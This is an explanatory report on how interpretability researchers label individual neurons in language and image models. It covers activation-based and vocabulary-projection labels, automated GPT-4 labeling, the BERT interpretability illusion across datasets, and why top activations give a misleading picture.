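# How token-level labels for neurons can mislead researchers about what a model represents

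## How do researchers put a name on a neuron?

A neuron label is a short description of what one neuron in a neural network represents. Interpretability researchers, who study how these networks arrive at their outputs, have labeled hundreds of thousands of neurons in language models, at first by hand and since 2023 mostly with the help of other language models. Someone who wants to know where a model handles French geography can search the labels for a match. Most labels are based on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Such a label comes either from the texts on which the neuron is most active or from the tokens that the neuron makes the model more likely to write next.

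### What a neuron computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token of a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and pass it through a stack of layers. Researchers call this vector the residual stream because every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

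Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer), which works on each position separately. The neurons are the hidden units of the MLPs. MLPs hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*).

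A neuron in a recent model has three vectors of weights, all as long as the residual stream. Write $x$ for the residual stream at some token. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, give the neuron's whole contribution as

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{gate}\cdot x)\;\times\;(w_{in}\cdot x)\;\times\;w_{out}$$

The two dot products measure how far $x$ points along the gate weights and along the input weights. SiLU, which some papers call Swish, is the function $z/(1+e^{-z})$. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, which opens the gate, and brings large negative ones close to zero, which nearly shuts it. Multiplying the SiLU of the gate dot product by the input dot product gives the neuron's activation on that token. The neuron then adds its activation times $w_{out}$, its output vector, to the residual stream.

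A neuron's output vector is fixed, and the context determines how much of it the neuron adds or subtracts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Older models such as GPT-2 have no separate gate, and their neurons can subtract only a little because their activations, though often negative, never fall far below zero. Llama, OLMo and Gemma all use gates (Gemma with a slightly different function in place of SiLU), and their activations can be strongly negative when the gate is open and the second factor is negative.

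### Labels from the texts that activate a neuron

To get an input-based label, a researcher picks a dataset, runs the model over it and records the neuron's activation on every token. The researcher then sorts the records by activation, reads a couple of dozen of the top activating examples and writes down what they have in common.

The procedure comes from work on image recognition. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) took one unit of a network at a time, computed its activation on about 10 million image regions and displayed the regions with the highest values. Some units matched people or printed text, others dot patterns or reflections. Whoever looked at the pictures had to name the units. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) showed crowd workers the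 60 image segments that activated a unit most, and asked them to name the common theme and mark any image that did not fit. For around 60% of the units in each layer, more than three-quarters of the images fitted the name. *Network Dissection* (2017) replaced the workers with a collection of images in which people had already marked a broad set of concepts, and measured how well each unit matched each concept.

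Geva, Schuster and colleagues did much the same for text. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles and computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training data. Graduate students then read the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most and looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of them. They found a pattern for every neuron. For example, one neuron in the first layer had top prefixes that ended in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer had top prefixes about television shows. Neurons in the lower layers generally responded to surface patterns, such as a shared final word, and those in the upper layers to topics.

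These results made neurons look interpretable, but they also gave some reason to doubt that one phrase could describe a neuron. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, and between a fifth and a third of the top examples fitted none of these patterns.

### Labels from the tokens a neuron promotes

An output-based label needs no dataset. A neuron's output vector has the same length as the residual stream, so a researcher can multiply it by the model's output matrix directly, as though it were the finished vector at the end of the last layer. This is vocabulary projection. In the version that Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, use, the formula is

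$$s = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(w_{out})$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix and LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before its final step. The result $s$ holds one number per token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest numbers are those that the neuron promotes, and the tokens with the lowest are those that it suppresses. The researcher reads off the top 30 or 50 and looks for a theme, as before.

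Why should such a list say anything about the neuron in general, when the model has seen no text? The argument is due to Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. Leave the rescaling aside, and let $a$ be the neuron's activation and $e_t$ the row of the output matrix for token $t$. The neuron then adds

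$$a\,(e_t\cdot w_{out})$$

to the score of $t$. The activation depends on the text but is the same for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product differs from token to token but is the same for every text. A larger activation therefore stretches the list without reordering it, and the ranking belongs to the neuron's weights alone.

To test whether people could interpret the rankings, Geva and Caciularu's team had graduate students look for themes in the top 30 tokens for 280 output vectors from GPT-2 and the earlier study's Wikipedia model. A theme had to cover at least four tokens. One list included "kg, percent, spread, total, yards, pounds, hours". The students could connect 37% of the top tokens to a theme in GPT-2 and 55% in the Wikipedia model. For lists from random vectors, which didn't belong to any neuron, the shares were 16% and 23%. The real vectors are clearly more meaningful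 than random ones, but a reader looking for a theme will quite often find one in a random list.

One condition of the method is that early layers need to write in the same coordinates as the last layer, because the model applies its output matrix only to the final vector. Geva, Schuster and colleagues, who used the projection in 2020, called this assumption naive. They compared the token each neuron promoted most with the token that actually came next in the example that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, which is still low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

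The other condition is a positive activation. If the activation is negative, the neuron subtracts its output vector, which reverses the order of the list. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector corresponds closely to the token "again". On 67.7% of the tokens in their sample, the gate was open and the other factor was negative, so the neuron made "again" less likely. The strongest negative activations came mostly before other adverbs, such as "meanwhile" and "instead".

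### One neuron, two labels

To compare the two procedures, suppose a model's residual stream has only three numbers, and one of its neurons has gate weights (1, 1, 0), input weights (1, 0, −1) and output vector (0, 0.5, 1). The table shows the calculation of the neuron's activation at the last word of four texts.

| Text | $x$ | Gate weights · $x$ | SiLU of that | Input weights · $x$ | Activation |
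|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We bought tickets for the Louvre | (2, 1, 0) | 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.7 |
| They climbed the Eiffel | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.76 | 2 | 3.5 |
| She lives in Paris | (0, −2, 1) | −2 | −0.24 | −1 | 0.2 |
| He burned the toast | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.73 | −1 | −0.7 |

A researcher who sorts these texts by activation sees the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower at the top and writes "Paris landmarks".

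For the output side, suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, with these rows in the output matrix: "Paris" (0, 1, 1), "France" (1, 1, 0.5), "museum" (1, 0, 0.5) and "butter" (0, −1, 0). Without the rescaling, their dot products with the output vector are 1.5, 1, 0.5 and −0.5. A second researcher, who has only this list, labels the neuron "Paris and France". At the word "Louvre", the neuron adds 5.7 × 1.5, or about 8.6, to the score of "Paris". At "toast", it subtracts about 1.1 from it.

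Neither researcher has made a mistake. Someone who had to shorten each label to one word might well choose "Paris" both times, but the neuron is almost inactive on the word "Paris" itself.

The inputs and outputs of real units can also suggest different labels. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a unit that activates mainly on sentences about business and finance and promotes words related to war. Either label alone would mislead, but together they point to phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" in a text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its published input-based label does not mention John. A plain vocabulary projection would need care too, because the neuron promotes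 "John" when its activation is negative, which subtracts its output vector.

### Handing the work to a language model

Geva and Caciularu's annotators took eight and a half minutes on average to read one list of promoted tokens. At that pace, one person would need more than 43,000 hours to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. In May 2023, a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons instead. Their pipeline, described in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), produces input-based labels, and most later work has followed it.

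In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data and, for each neuron, picked the five excerpts with the highest activations. (The account by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, gives the figures as 50,000 texts and the top 20.) They then gave GPT-4 these excerpts as a list of tokens with their activations, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.

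The new element was an automatic grade. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, received the description and some new text, without the activations, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. The simulation score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. It is 1 when the two rise and fall together exactly and near 0 when the description doesn't help. The team also tried a stricter test, in which they replaced the real activations in GPT-2 with the predicted ones and measured how much its output changed. That test takes far more computing time, and Atkinson and Feucht report that the team mostly used the correlation because they found it a reasonable substitute.

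Most labels scored badly. OpenAI reported in its post of the same title that just over 1,000 neurons, about one in three hundred, had a score of at least 0.8, and that most of those were not very interesting. When Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same evidence in four simpler formats, the average score for randomly chosen neurons stayed at about 0.12, though scores improved for a weaker explainer, GPT-3.5. An audit by Huang and colleagues later in 2023 found that even a high score did not reliably mean that a label was accurate.

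Organisations still built public collections of labels around this method. Transluce, a research organisation, published labels for the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its system writes several candidate descriptions for each neuron and keeps the one with the best simulation score. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up a unit and its label, had added Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b by April 2026, according to its posted updates. In November 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire released an atlas of neurons from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the atlas's descriptions come from AI agents that run experiments on a neuron before describing it.

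Many entries in these collections are for features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), not neurons. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. Anthropic (2023) turned to features because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers can label features in much the same way as neurons. They can sort texts by a feature's activation on each token, and they can multiply its direction by the output matrix as they would a neuron's output vector. One Neuronpedia entry for a feature lists "liness" and "clean" as the top promoted tokens, which suggests cleanliness, but the top suppressed tokens are "yip", "sson" and "uld", which have no obvious theme. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applied the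 explainer method of Bills and colleagues to millions of SAE features. The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 using earlier methods.

### What the label "Paris" can mean

Someone who looks up a unit and finds the label "Paris" could take it as any of three claims.

The label "Paris" may mean that the unit fires on Paris, with high activation where the text mentions or concerns the city. This is a claim about inputs, and checking it takes a dataset and a record of activations. The label may instead mean that the unit promotes the word "Paris", which is a claim about outputs. Evidence for that comes from the output vector together with the sign of the activation, or better, from forcing the activation up on a set of prompts and measuring which tokens become more likely. The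 invented neuron above promotes the word "Paris" but hardly fires on it.

The most ambitious reading is that the model uses the unit to process information about Paris. If so, the unit should affect the model's answers about which river runs through the city or how long the train from London takes, even when the word "Paris" never appears in them. Sorting texts by how strongly they activate the unit cannot establish this, because a unit may be active without anything later in the model depending on it. Vocabulary projection cannot establish it either, because it measures only the output vector's direct effect on the next token and ignores what later layers do with that vector. Researchers have to intervene by switching the unit off (ablation) or forcing its activation up or down (steering), then check whether the model's handling of Paris changes.

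People with a practical purpose also tend to need to know what a neuron does in the model. One reason OpenAI gave for its project was that outputs alone might not reveal whether a model relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception. In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that its labels leave out everything a neuron does downstream, and gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. That neuron might prepare a capital letter for the next word or add one to a count of sentences. If the activations were the same, GPT-4 would have the same evidence in both cases, and the label "full stops" would get the same score.

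## Why does the same neuron get different names on different datasets?

An input-based label depends on which texts the researcher sorts by activation. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, when they tried to name units in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They looked at which of 164,246 questions from the website Quora most strongly activated a unit they called neuron 221. The top examples included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so "song titles" would have been a reasonable label.

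The team then gave the same model 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia passages. The top examples for neuron 221 now included sentences about a football club's plans for a stadium, a pilot who rammed a German bomber in 1940 and the band Queen's new recording contract. All three opened with a full date, so the label "dated events" would fit them well. In 198,085 sentences from novels, the top examples had characters taking a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat.

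Each of these patterns is clear in one dataset and absent from the other two. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Their finding helped turn the field away from neurons. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap still listed it among the reasons most interpretability tools use something other than neurons.

### Random directions look just as meaningful

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, the team added 203,736 more sentences from Wikipedia, which brought the total to 624,712 in four datasets. BERT places a special token at the start of every sentence, and the team used the final-layer vector of that token, a list of 768 numbers, to stand for the whole sentence. They treated each of the 768 positions as a neuron. If $e$ is the vector of a sentence, the activation of neuron $d$ is

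$$e\cdot x_d$$

where $x_d$ has a 1 in position $d$ and zeros everywhere else. Put this way, nothing stops a researcher from replacing $x_d$ with a vector of random numbers and sorting the sentences by that instead. The team did so, to see what the top examples for an arbitrary direction would look like.

Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, each set from a single dataset. A set contained the top examples for a randomly chosen neuron, the top examples for a random direction, or ten random sentences. The annotators knew the dataset but not whether the sentences were top examples or random. Two people judged each set, and a pattern could be anything that at least three of the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or their length.

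| What the annotators read | Number of sets | Both found a pattern | They disagreed | Average number of sentences that fitted a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four datasets, so neuron 221 was typical. However, the samples were small, with only five to eight neuron sets from each dataset. Both annotators found a pattern in all 14 sets from the two Wikipedia datasets but in only three of the six from novels.

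The neurons' top sentences shared a pattern 80% of the time, against 14% for random sentences. But the top sentences for random directions, which have no particular function in BERT, shared a pattern just as often, and those patterns covered as many of the sentences. A readable pattern in a neuron's top examples is therefore no evidence that the neuron is special, since a researcher could have found one in almost any direction. However, the graduate students who read lists of promoted tokens from GPT-2 connected more tokens to a theme for real output vectors than for random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) groups the BERT result with a more extreme finding of apparently interpretable features in untrained networks.

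### How one direction gets two names

Suppose, for example, that a model turns each sentence into two numbers and gives sentences on the same topic similar numbers. The neuron is the first number. The random direction is (0.6, 0.8), so a sentence's activation along it is 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second.

| Dataset | Topic | Position | Neuron (1, 0) | Random direction (0.6, 0.8) |
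|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Songs | (3, 4) | 3 | 5.0 |
| Questions | Mathematics | (1, 5) | 1 | 4.6 |
| Questions | Relationships | (2, 6) | 2 | 6.0 |
| Encyclopedia | Dated events | (3, −4) | 3 | −1.4 |
| Encyclopedia | Census figures | (1, −5) | 1 | −3.4 |
| Encyclopedia | Villages | (2, −3) | 2 | −1.2 |

Someone who sorts the questions by the neuron will call it "songs", and someone who sorts the encyclopedia will call it "dated events". The two topics have nothing in common except the first number. Sorting by the random direction works equally well, giving "relationships" in one dataset and "villages" in the other.

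The labels differ because the two datasets lie in different parts of the plane, one above the horizontal axis and one below it. Each label looks clean because each topic forms a tight cluster, so the sentences farthest in any given direction within a dataset tend to resemble each other. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed that BERT's sentence vectors are also separated by dataset and clustered by topic, and that annotators add to the effect by seeing patterns that aren't there.

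### Testing the three causes

To check whether the four datasets occupy separate regions of the vector space, the team trained a linear classifier to identify a sentence's dataset from its vector alone, which it did with high accuracy. They also compared each neuron's top ten activations between pairs of datasets and found that the two ranges overlapped in 38% of cases. Where they overlap, there is no clear reason to prefer either dataset's label for the neuron. Where they don't, merging the two datasets would produce a single label, but only because all ten top examples would come from the same dataset. Adding a third dataset with still higher activations could change that label too.

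The test for clustering is more involved. If a neuron's top sentences all come from one cluster, they should be about as close to each other as they are to their nearest neighbors in the full 768-dimensional space. The team made one histogram of the similarities among the top sentences and another of the similarities between those sentences and their ten nearest neighbors. If bar $i$ has height $a_i$ in the first histogram and $b_i$ in the second, the team's measure of overlap is

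$$\frac{\min(a_1,b_1)+\min(a_2,b_2)+\cdots}{\max(a_1,b_1)+\max(a_2,b_2)+\cdots}$$

which is 1 for identical histograms and 0 for histograms with no overlap. The average was 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004). Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns come primarily from clusters. That seems too strong. Both averages are close to zero, and within the two Wikipedia datasets the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. Clustering plays some part, but it's hard to tell from these figures how large a part.

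A few odd sentences also appear in the top-ten lists of many neurons. One Quora question, about a line in a Dr. Dre song, was a top example for 56 neurons. The 1% of Quora sentences farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in these lists. Many of these outliers contain quotation marks inside quotation marks, as do the song questions that activated neuron 221, so punctuation may explain its "song titles" label as much as music does. Outliers don't fully explain the illusion, though, because it persisted when the team removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

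The annotators differed a great deal in how readily they saw patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another found 40 in 25. Some of the labels probably come from annotators seeing patterns that weren't there, but if most of the labels did, the random sentences would have scored far higher than 14%.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can represent a concept. A *global* concept has a direction along which it becomes more common, whatever sentence you start from. A *dataset-level* concept also has such a direction, but it works only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie. A *local* concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which the concept keeps becoming more common.

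In the invented plane, "relationships" is a local concept, because moving right through the questions leads into the cluster and then out of it again. If mentions of money became steadily more common toward the right among the questions but not in the encyclopedia, money would be a dataset-level concept. If the word "was" became more common toward the right in both datasets, it would be a global concept and the most reliable description of the neuron. Someone reading the top examples would still label the neuron "songs" or "dated events".

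To look for global concepts in BERT, the team took the 915 tokens that appear at least 100 times in every dataset. For each neuron, they divided a dataset's sentences into five equal groups by activation, from lowest to highest, and counted each token in each group. They then measured how often the count rose at every step or fell at every step. For example, "quick" became steadily rarer in the Quora questions as neuron 275's activation increased. Five different counts can be ordered in 120 ways, only two of which are steady, so chance alone would produce a steady trend in 1.7% of cases.

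Within a single dataset, between 22.7% and 29.6% of neuron-token pairs had a steady trend, far more than the 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% had one in all four datasets, but this is also far above chance, which for four independent datasets is 1.7% to the fourth power, or about one in 13 million.

A stricter test is to compare the result with how often the trends within each dataset would agree by chance. Multiplying the rates for the four datasets gives about 0.06% of pairs with a trend in the same direction in all four. The actual figure is about 1.6%, some 25 times as high, though the calculation is rough because common tokens are more likely to show steady trends everywhere. BERT does have directions that keep some of their meaning from one dataset to another, but they are a minority. Of the trends that someone would find in a typical one of these datasets, only about one in 17 held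 in the same direction in the other three.

The tokens with the most such trends were mainly grammatical. Quotation marks came first, with 125 neurons, followed by "can", "is", "are" and "was". The test favors common words, because a token had to be frequent in all four datasets to count. Annotators could easily miss a concept of this kind, since few people who read ten questions about songs will notice how many contain "can". A direction may also combine several concepts. If it combined ten, each of the top ten sentences might illustrate a different one, and the reader would see no pattern.

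### Does this apply to real neurons?

In this study, unlike earlier in this report, a "neuron" is a single coordinate of BERT's residual stream, at one token, after the last layer. An MLP neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input, which gives some reason to expect it to learn a distinct role during training. A residual stream coordinate has no such function of its own, so it's less surprising that a random direction did just as well. MLP neurons might compare differently with random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at two earlier layers of BERT and thought the illusion occurred there too, but they left a full analysis, and a test on the vectors of individual tokens, to others.

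BERT is also old and, unlike the models people use today, learned to fill in missing words rather than continue a text. The special token's vector had no part in predicting words, so there was no output-based label that might have shown one of the three names to be better than the others.

Researchers can avoid choosing a dataset by generating inputs instead. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) sampled 924 units, which are positions in 768-number vectors, from BERT's 12 layers. For each unit, they started with a random input and adjusted it step by step to maximize the activation, without requiring the input to correspond to a word. The resulting inputs reached an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best real word, which is only about 3% as high.

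The artificial inputs were unreadable. Their average similarity to the nearest word was 0.12, compared with 0.67 for "sofa" and "couch" and 0.15 for "sofa" and "unit". Baeumel and colleagues take this as evidence that single neurons don't encode words. But the search may have found inputs unlike anything BERT receives, since they lie in a separate part of the space from real words. In that case, the 3% is weak evidence about what the units do with actual text.

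### Neurons that predict a single token

Some MLP neurons may escape the problem. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied what they call next-token neurons, whose output vectors point strongly toward one token. In the notation of the previous section, they gave each neuron the score

$$\max_t\,(e_t\cdot w_{out})$$

which is the largest dot product between its output vector and the row of any token $t$ in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 Large they picked the 40 neurons with the highest scores in each of the last five layers. They argue that such a neuron is more likely to behave consistently, because it helps to predict the same token whatever the context.

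Their other defense was to take examples from a mixed dataset, the Pile, which includes code, books and academic writing. They counted how many parts of the Pile were represented in each of 50 sets of top examples. Every set included examples from at least two parts, and 43 included examples from three to six.

Neo and colleagues are right to say only that their approach "may avoid this illusion", because they never labeled the same neurons on separate datasets to see whether the names agreed. They also point out that the illusion could return if a neuron activated most strongly in only one kind of text, since all the top examples might then come from a single part of the Pile.

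The tokens a neuron promotes stay the same across datasets. One neuron in GPT-2 Large promotes "number", and different attention heads activate it in phrases like "peaked at number one" and "passport number". Its input-based label might well be "chart positions" on a dataset of music journalism, and it might be "identification numbers" on a dataset of official forms. The output-based label "number" would be right for both. This advantage applies to few neurons, however. The 200 chosen for the study are about a tenth of a percent of those in the model.

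### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have directly replicated the 2021 experiment on a recent language model, though several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine closely related questions.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask whether a neuron in an image model keeps its label when the dataset changes. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, and label the neuron again. They do this 100 times, then list the most frequent labels until the list covers at least 95 of the rounds. A stable neuron has a short list. In a test on the image model ResNet-50, labels from Network Dissection were more stable than those from CLIP-Dissect, a newer method that also gave more abstract labels, such as "bibliographic".

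They also prove how far a measured match between a label and a neuron can be from the true one. Suppose the measure is accuracy, the share of images on which the label and the neuron agree. With $n$ images and $|C|$ candidate labels, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that every measured accuracy is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true value. For 10,000 images, 1,000 candidates and a probability of 95%, that is 2.3 percentage points. But the "true" value here is the accuracy on the population from which the images came. A larger sample gives a better estimate for that population and no information about any other. If someone resampled the Quora questions a hundred times, neuron 221 might be called "song titles" every time, because no resample could contain a sentence about the Battle of Britain.

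Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, compared different kinds of text using MLP neurons in five language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had used the name "hallucination neurons" for the fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons whose activity predicts that the model is about to give a false answer. Vaddi and Vaddi trained classifiers to pick out such neurons in six domains, including law, finance and computer code, and tested each classifier on the other five. They measured the chance that a classifier rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be false than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. The average was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 in a new one.

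Some classifiers transferred even worse. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgments, which means that the activity it took as a sign of error was more often a sign of a correct answer. The test sets were small, however, with as few as 26 examples. Across domains, a "hallucination" could be a wrong answer to a trivia question, a misjudged tone in financial news or a missed security flaw in code, and it isn't obvious that one group of neurons should track all of these. Even within a domain, retraining the classifier with a different random seed changed which neurons it chose. Of the neurons chosen in either of two runs, an average of 47% were chosen in both.

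Results differ less when the datasets are more alike. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) examined Gemma 3 4B on three question-answering datasets. No neuron was on the list of hallucination neurons for all three, yet a classifier trained on any one dataset kept some predictive power on the other two. A description can therefore hold for a group of neurons even though the neurons in the group change with the dataset. But a single neuron labeled "hallucination" on one dataset may not get that label on another.

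### Which texts should count?

The question came up again in November 2026, after Goodfire published two optimistic accounts of neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in very large models. Tigges and colleagues supported this with experiments that included random directions for comparison. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) welcomed the work but asked which prompts and documents it had used.

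The argument starts from the purpose of interpretability. Researchers want to explain harmful or unexpected behavior and, if possible, to anticipate it. Such behavior tends to appear in unfamiliar situations, so an explanation that works on familiar text has passed the easier test. The post suggests asking whether an explanation predicts the model's behavior better than simply reading the prompt would. It also lists five kinds of text to try:

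- made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random strings of words
- "glitch" tokens, which set off strange behavior
- system prompts and other documents that training has given special weight
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

The post reports no experiment, so it doesn't show that Goodfire's descriptions fail on any of these. The BERT study gives some reason to check, because a neuron's label there changed between questions and encyclopedia articles, which are both ordinary kinds of text. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) concludes that researchers should choose their dataset carefully or confirm a label on several datasets.

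More varied data won't always be enough, because a new dataset may differ from the old one in many ways at once. *Position* (2026) recommends controlled changes that keep the supposed mechanism in place and remove the alternatives. For neuron 221, researchers could test questions about songs without quotation marks, then questions that have quotation marks but aren't about songs.

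## What do the strongest activations leave out?

Even a large and varied dataset can produce a misleading label, because the label rests on only a few of the unit's activations. OpenAI gave GPT-4 five excerpts per neuron, and the graduate students who labeled neurons for Geva and colleagues read 25. These examples are the strongest activations among what may be millions, not a random sample, and the ordinary activations can look quite different.

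Suppose a neuron fires on 10,000 tokens, 9,500 in recipes and 500 in chess commentary, and tends to fire more strongly on the chess tokens.

| Activation | Firings in recipes | Firings in chess commentary |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 6 to 8 | 500 | 250 |
| 4 to 6 | 3,000 | 150 |
| 0 to 4 | 6,000 | 0 |

The top twenty examples all come from the first row, so a researcher who reads them will label the unit "chess" and see no sign that it also activates on recipes. If the midpoint of each range is typical of its row, chess accounts for only about 10% of the unit's total activation, and so for about 10% of what the unit adds to the residual stream.

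A random sample of twenty firings would reveal the recipes, but it would have a 36% chance (0.95^20) of including no chess. Drawing twenty firings from each row works better, because all twenty from the first row would be chess, as would about seven from the second and one from the third.

Precision and recall help describe such errors. A label's precision is how often the unit fires on inputs that fit the label, and its recall is the share of the unit's firings that the label covers. The label "chess" has a recall of 5%, but its precision is unknown because the table doesn't count the chess commentary on which the unit stayed inactive.

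### Weaker activations can follow another pattern

A neuron in the image model ResNet-50 behaves much like the invented unit. Its strongest activations are on snow and skiing, but at lower levels it responds mostly to dogs and similar animals. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found this by dividing the neuron's activations into eight equal ranges and counting the kinds of images in each. Earlier labeling methods had missed the response to dogs. Another neuron they examined responds to birds at every level, though the species differ.

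Missing the dogs would matter little if the weaker activations had no effect on the model. To find out, Oikarinen and Weng switched off each of ResNet-50's neurons in turn and ran the model on the 50,000 images of a standard test set. (A "neuron" here is a channel, which looks for the same pattern all over an image, and its activation is the average over the image.) They defined the neuron's impact on image $i$ as

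$$I_i=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c_i-c_i'}{\sum_j c_j}-\frac{L_i-L_i'}{\sum_j L_j}\right)$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the model classifies the image correctly and 0 if it doesn't, $L_i$ is the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its prediction is), and $c_i'$ and $L_i'$ are the same quantities with the neuron switched off. They then ranked the images by activation and added up the absolute impacts, starting from the top.

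| Images with the highest activations | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last group of layers | Share of impact, all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 15 matters almost nine times as much as an average image, but the 15 together account for only about a quarter of one percent of the neuron's impact. The labeling method MILAN uses 15 images, and CLIP-Dissect uses 100.

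Oikarinen and Weng describe the impact as spread "quite evenly" across inputs. That description fits the first layer much better than the last group, where a tenth of the images account for almost two-fifths of the impact. Their design may also exaggerate the role of moderate activations. Setting a neuron to zero removes both its usual activity and any departure from it, so a channel that is moderately active on nearly every image will seem to affect nearly every image. Replacing the activation with its average would have separated the effect of the departures from the effect of the usual activity.

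The main reply to this criticism is that most of a neuron's influence comes from its strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that most of this influence came from activations above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd in the language model they studied. Even so, those two ranges contain 60,000 of every million activations, far more than twenty. The finding may also depend on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 models need 21.5% to 37.9% of their neurons on each token to predict almost as well as they do with all of them, compared with about 7.8% in the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

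### Patterns that never reach the top

A list of the top twenty activations can leave out strong activations too. If a unit responds about equally strongly to dozens of patterns, the one that activates it slightly more may take nearly every place on the list.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found a case of this while searching for neurons that represent particular concepts. They trained sparse probes, which are classifiers that predict a property of a text, such as its language, from the activations of only a few neurons. Limiting a probe to one neuron picks out the neuron that predicts the property best. The team probed for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

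Some of the properties were two-word phrases that mean something different from their parts, such as "prime factors". For each phrase, the team found many neurons that fired on the phrase but not on either word in other combinations. On much more text, these neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases, so they weren't dedicated to one phrase as they had first seemed. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". When the team ran this neuron on 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). A researcher who saw only that list would probably have called it a German neuron. Collecting more text doesn't solve the problem, because a larger corpus gives a rare pattern more chances to fill the list.

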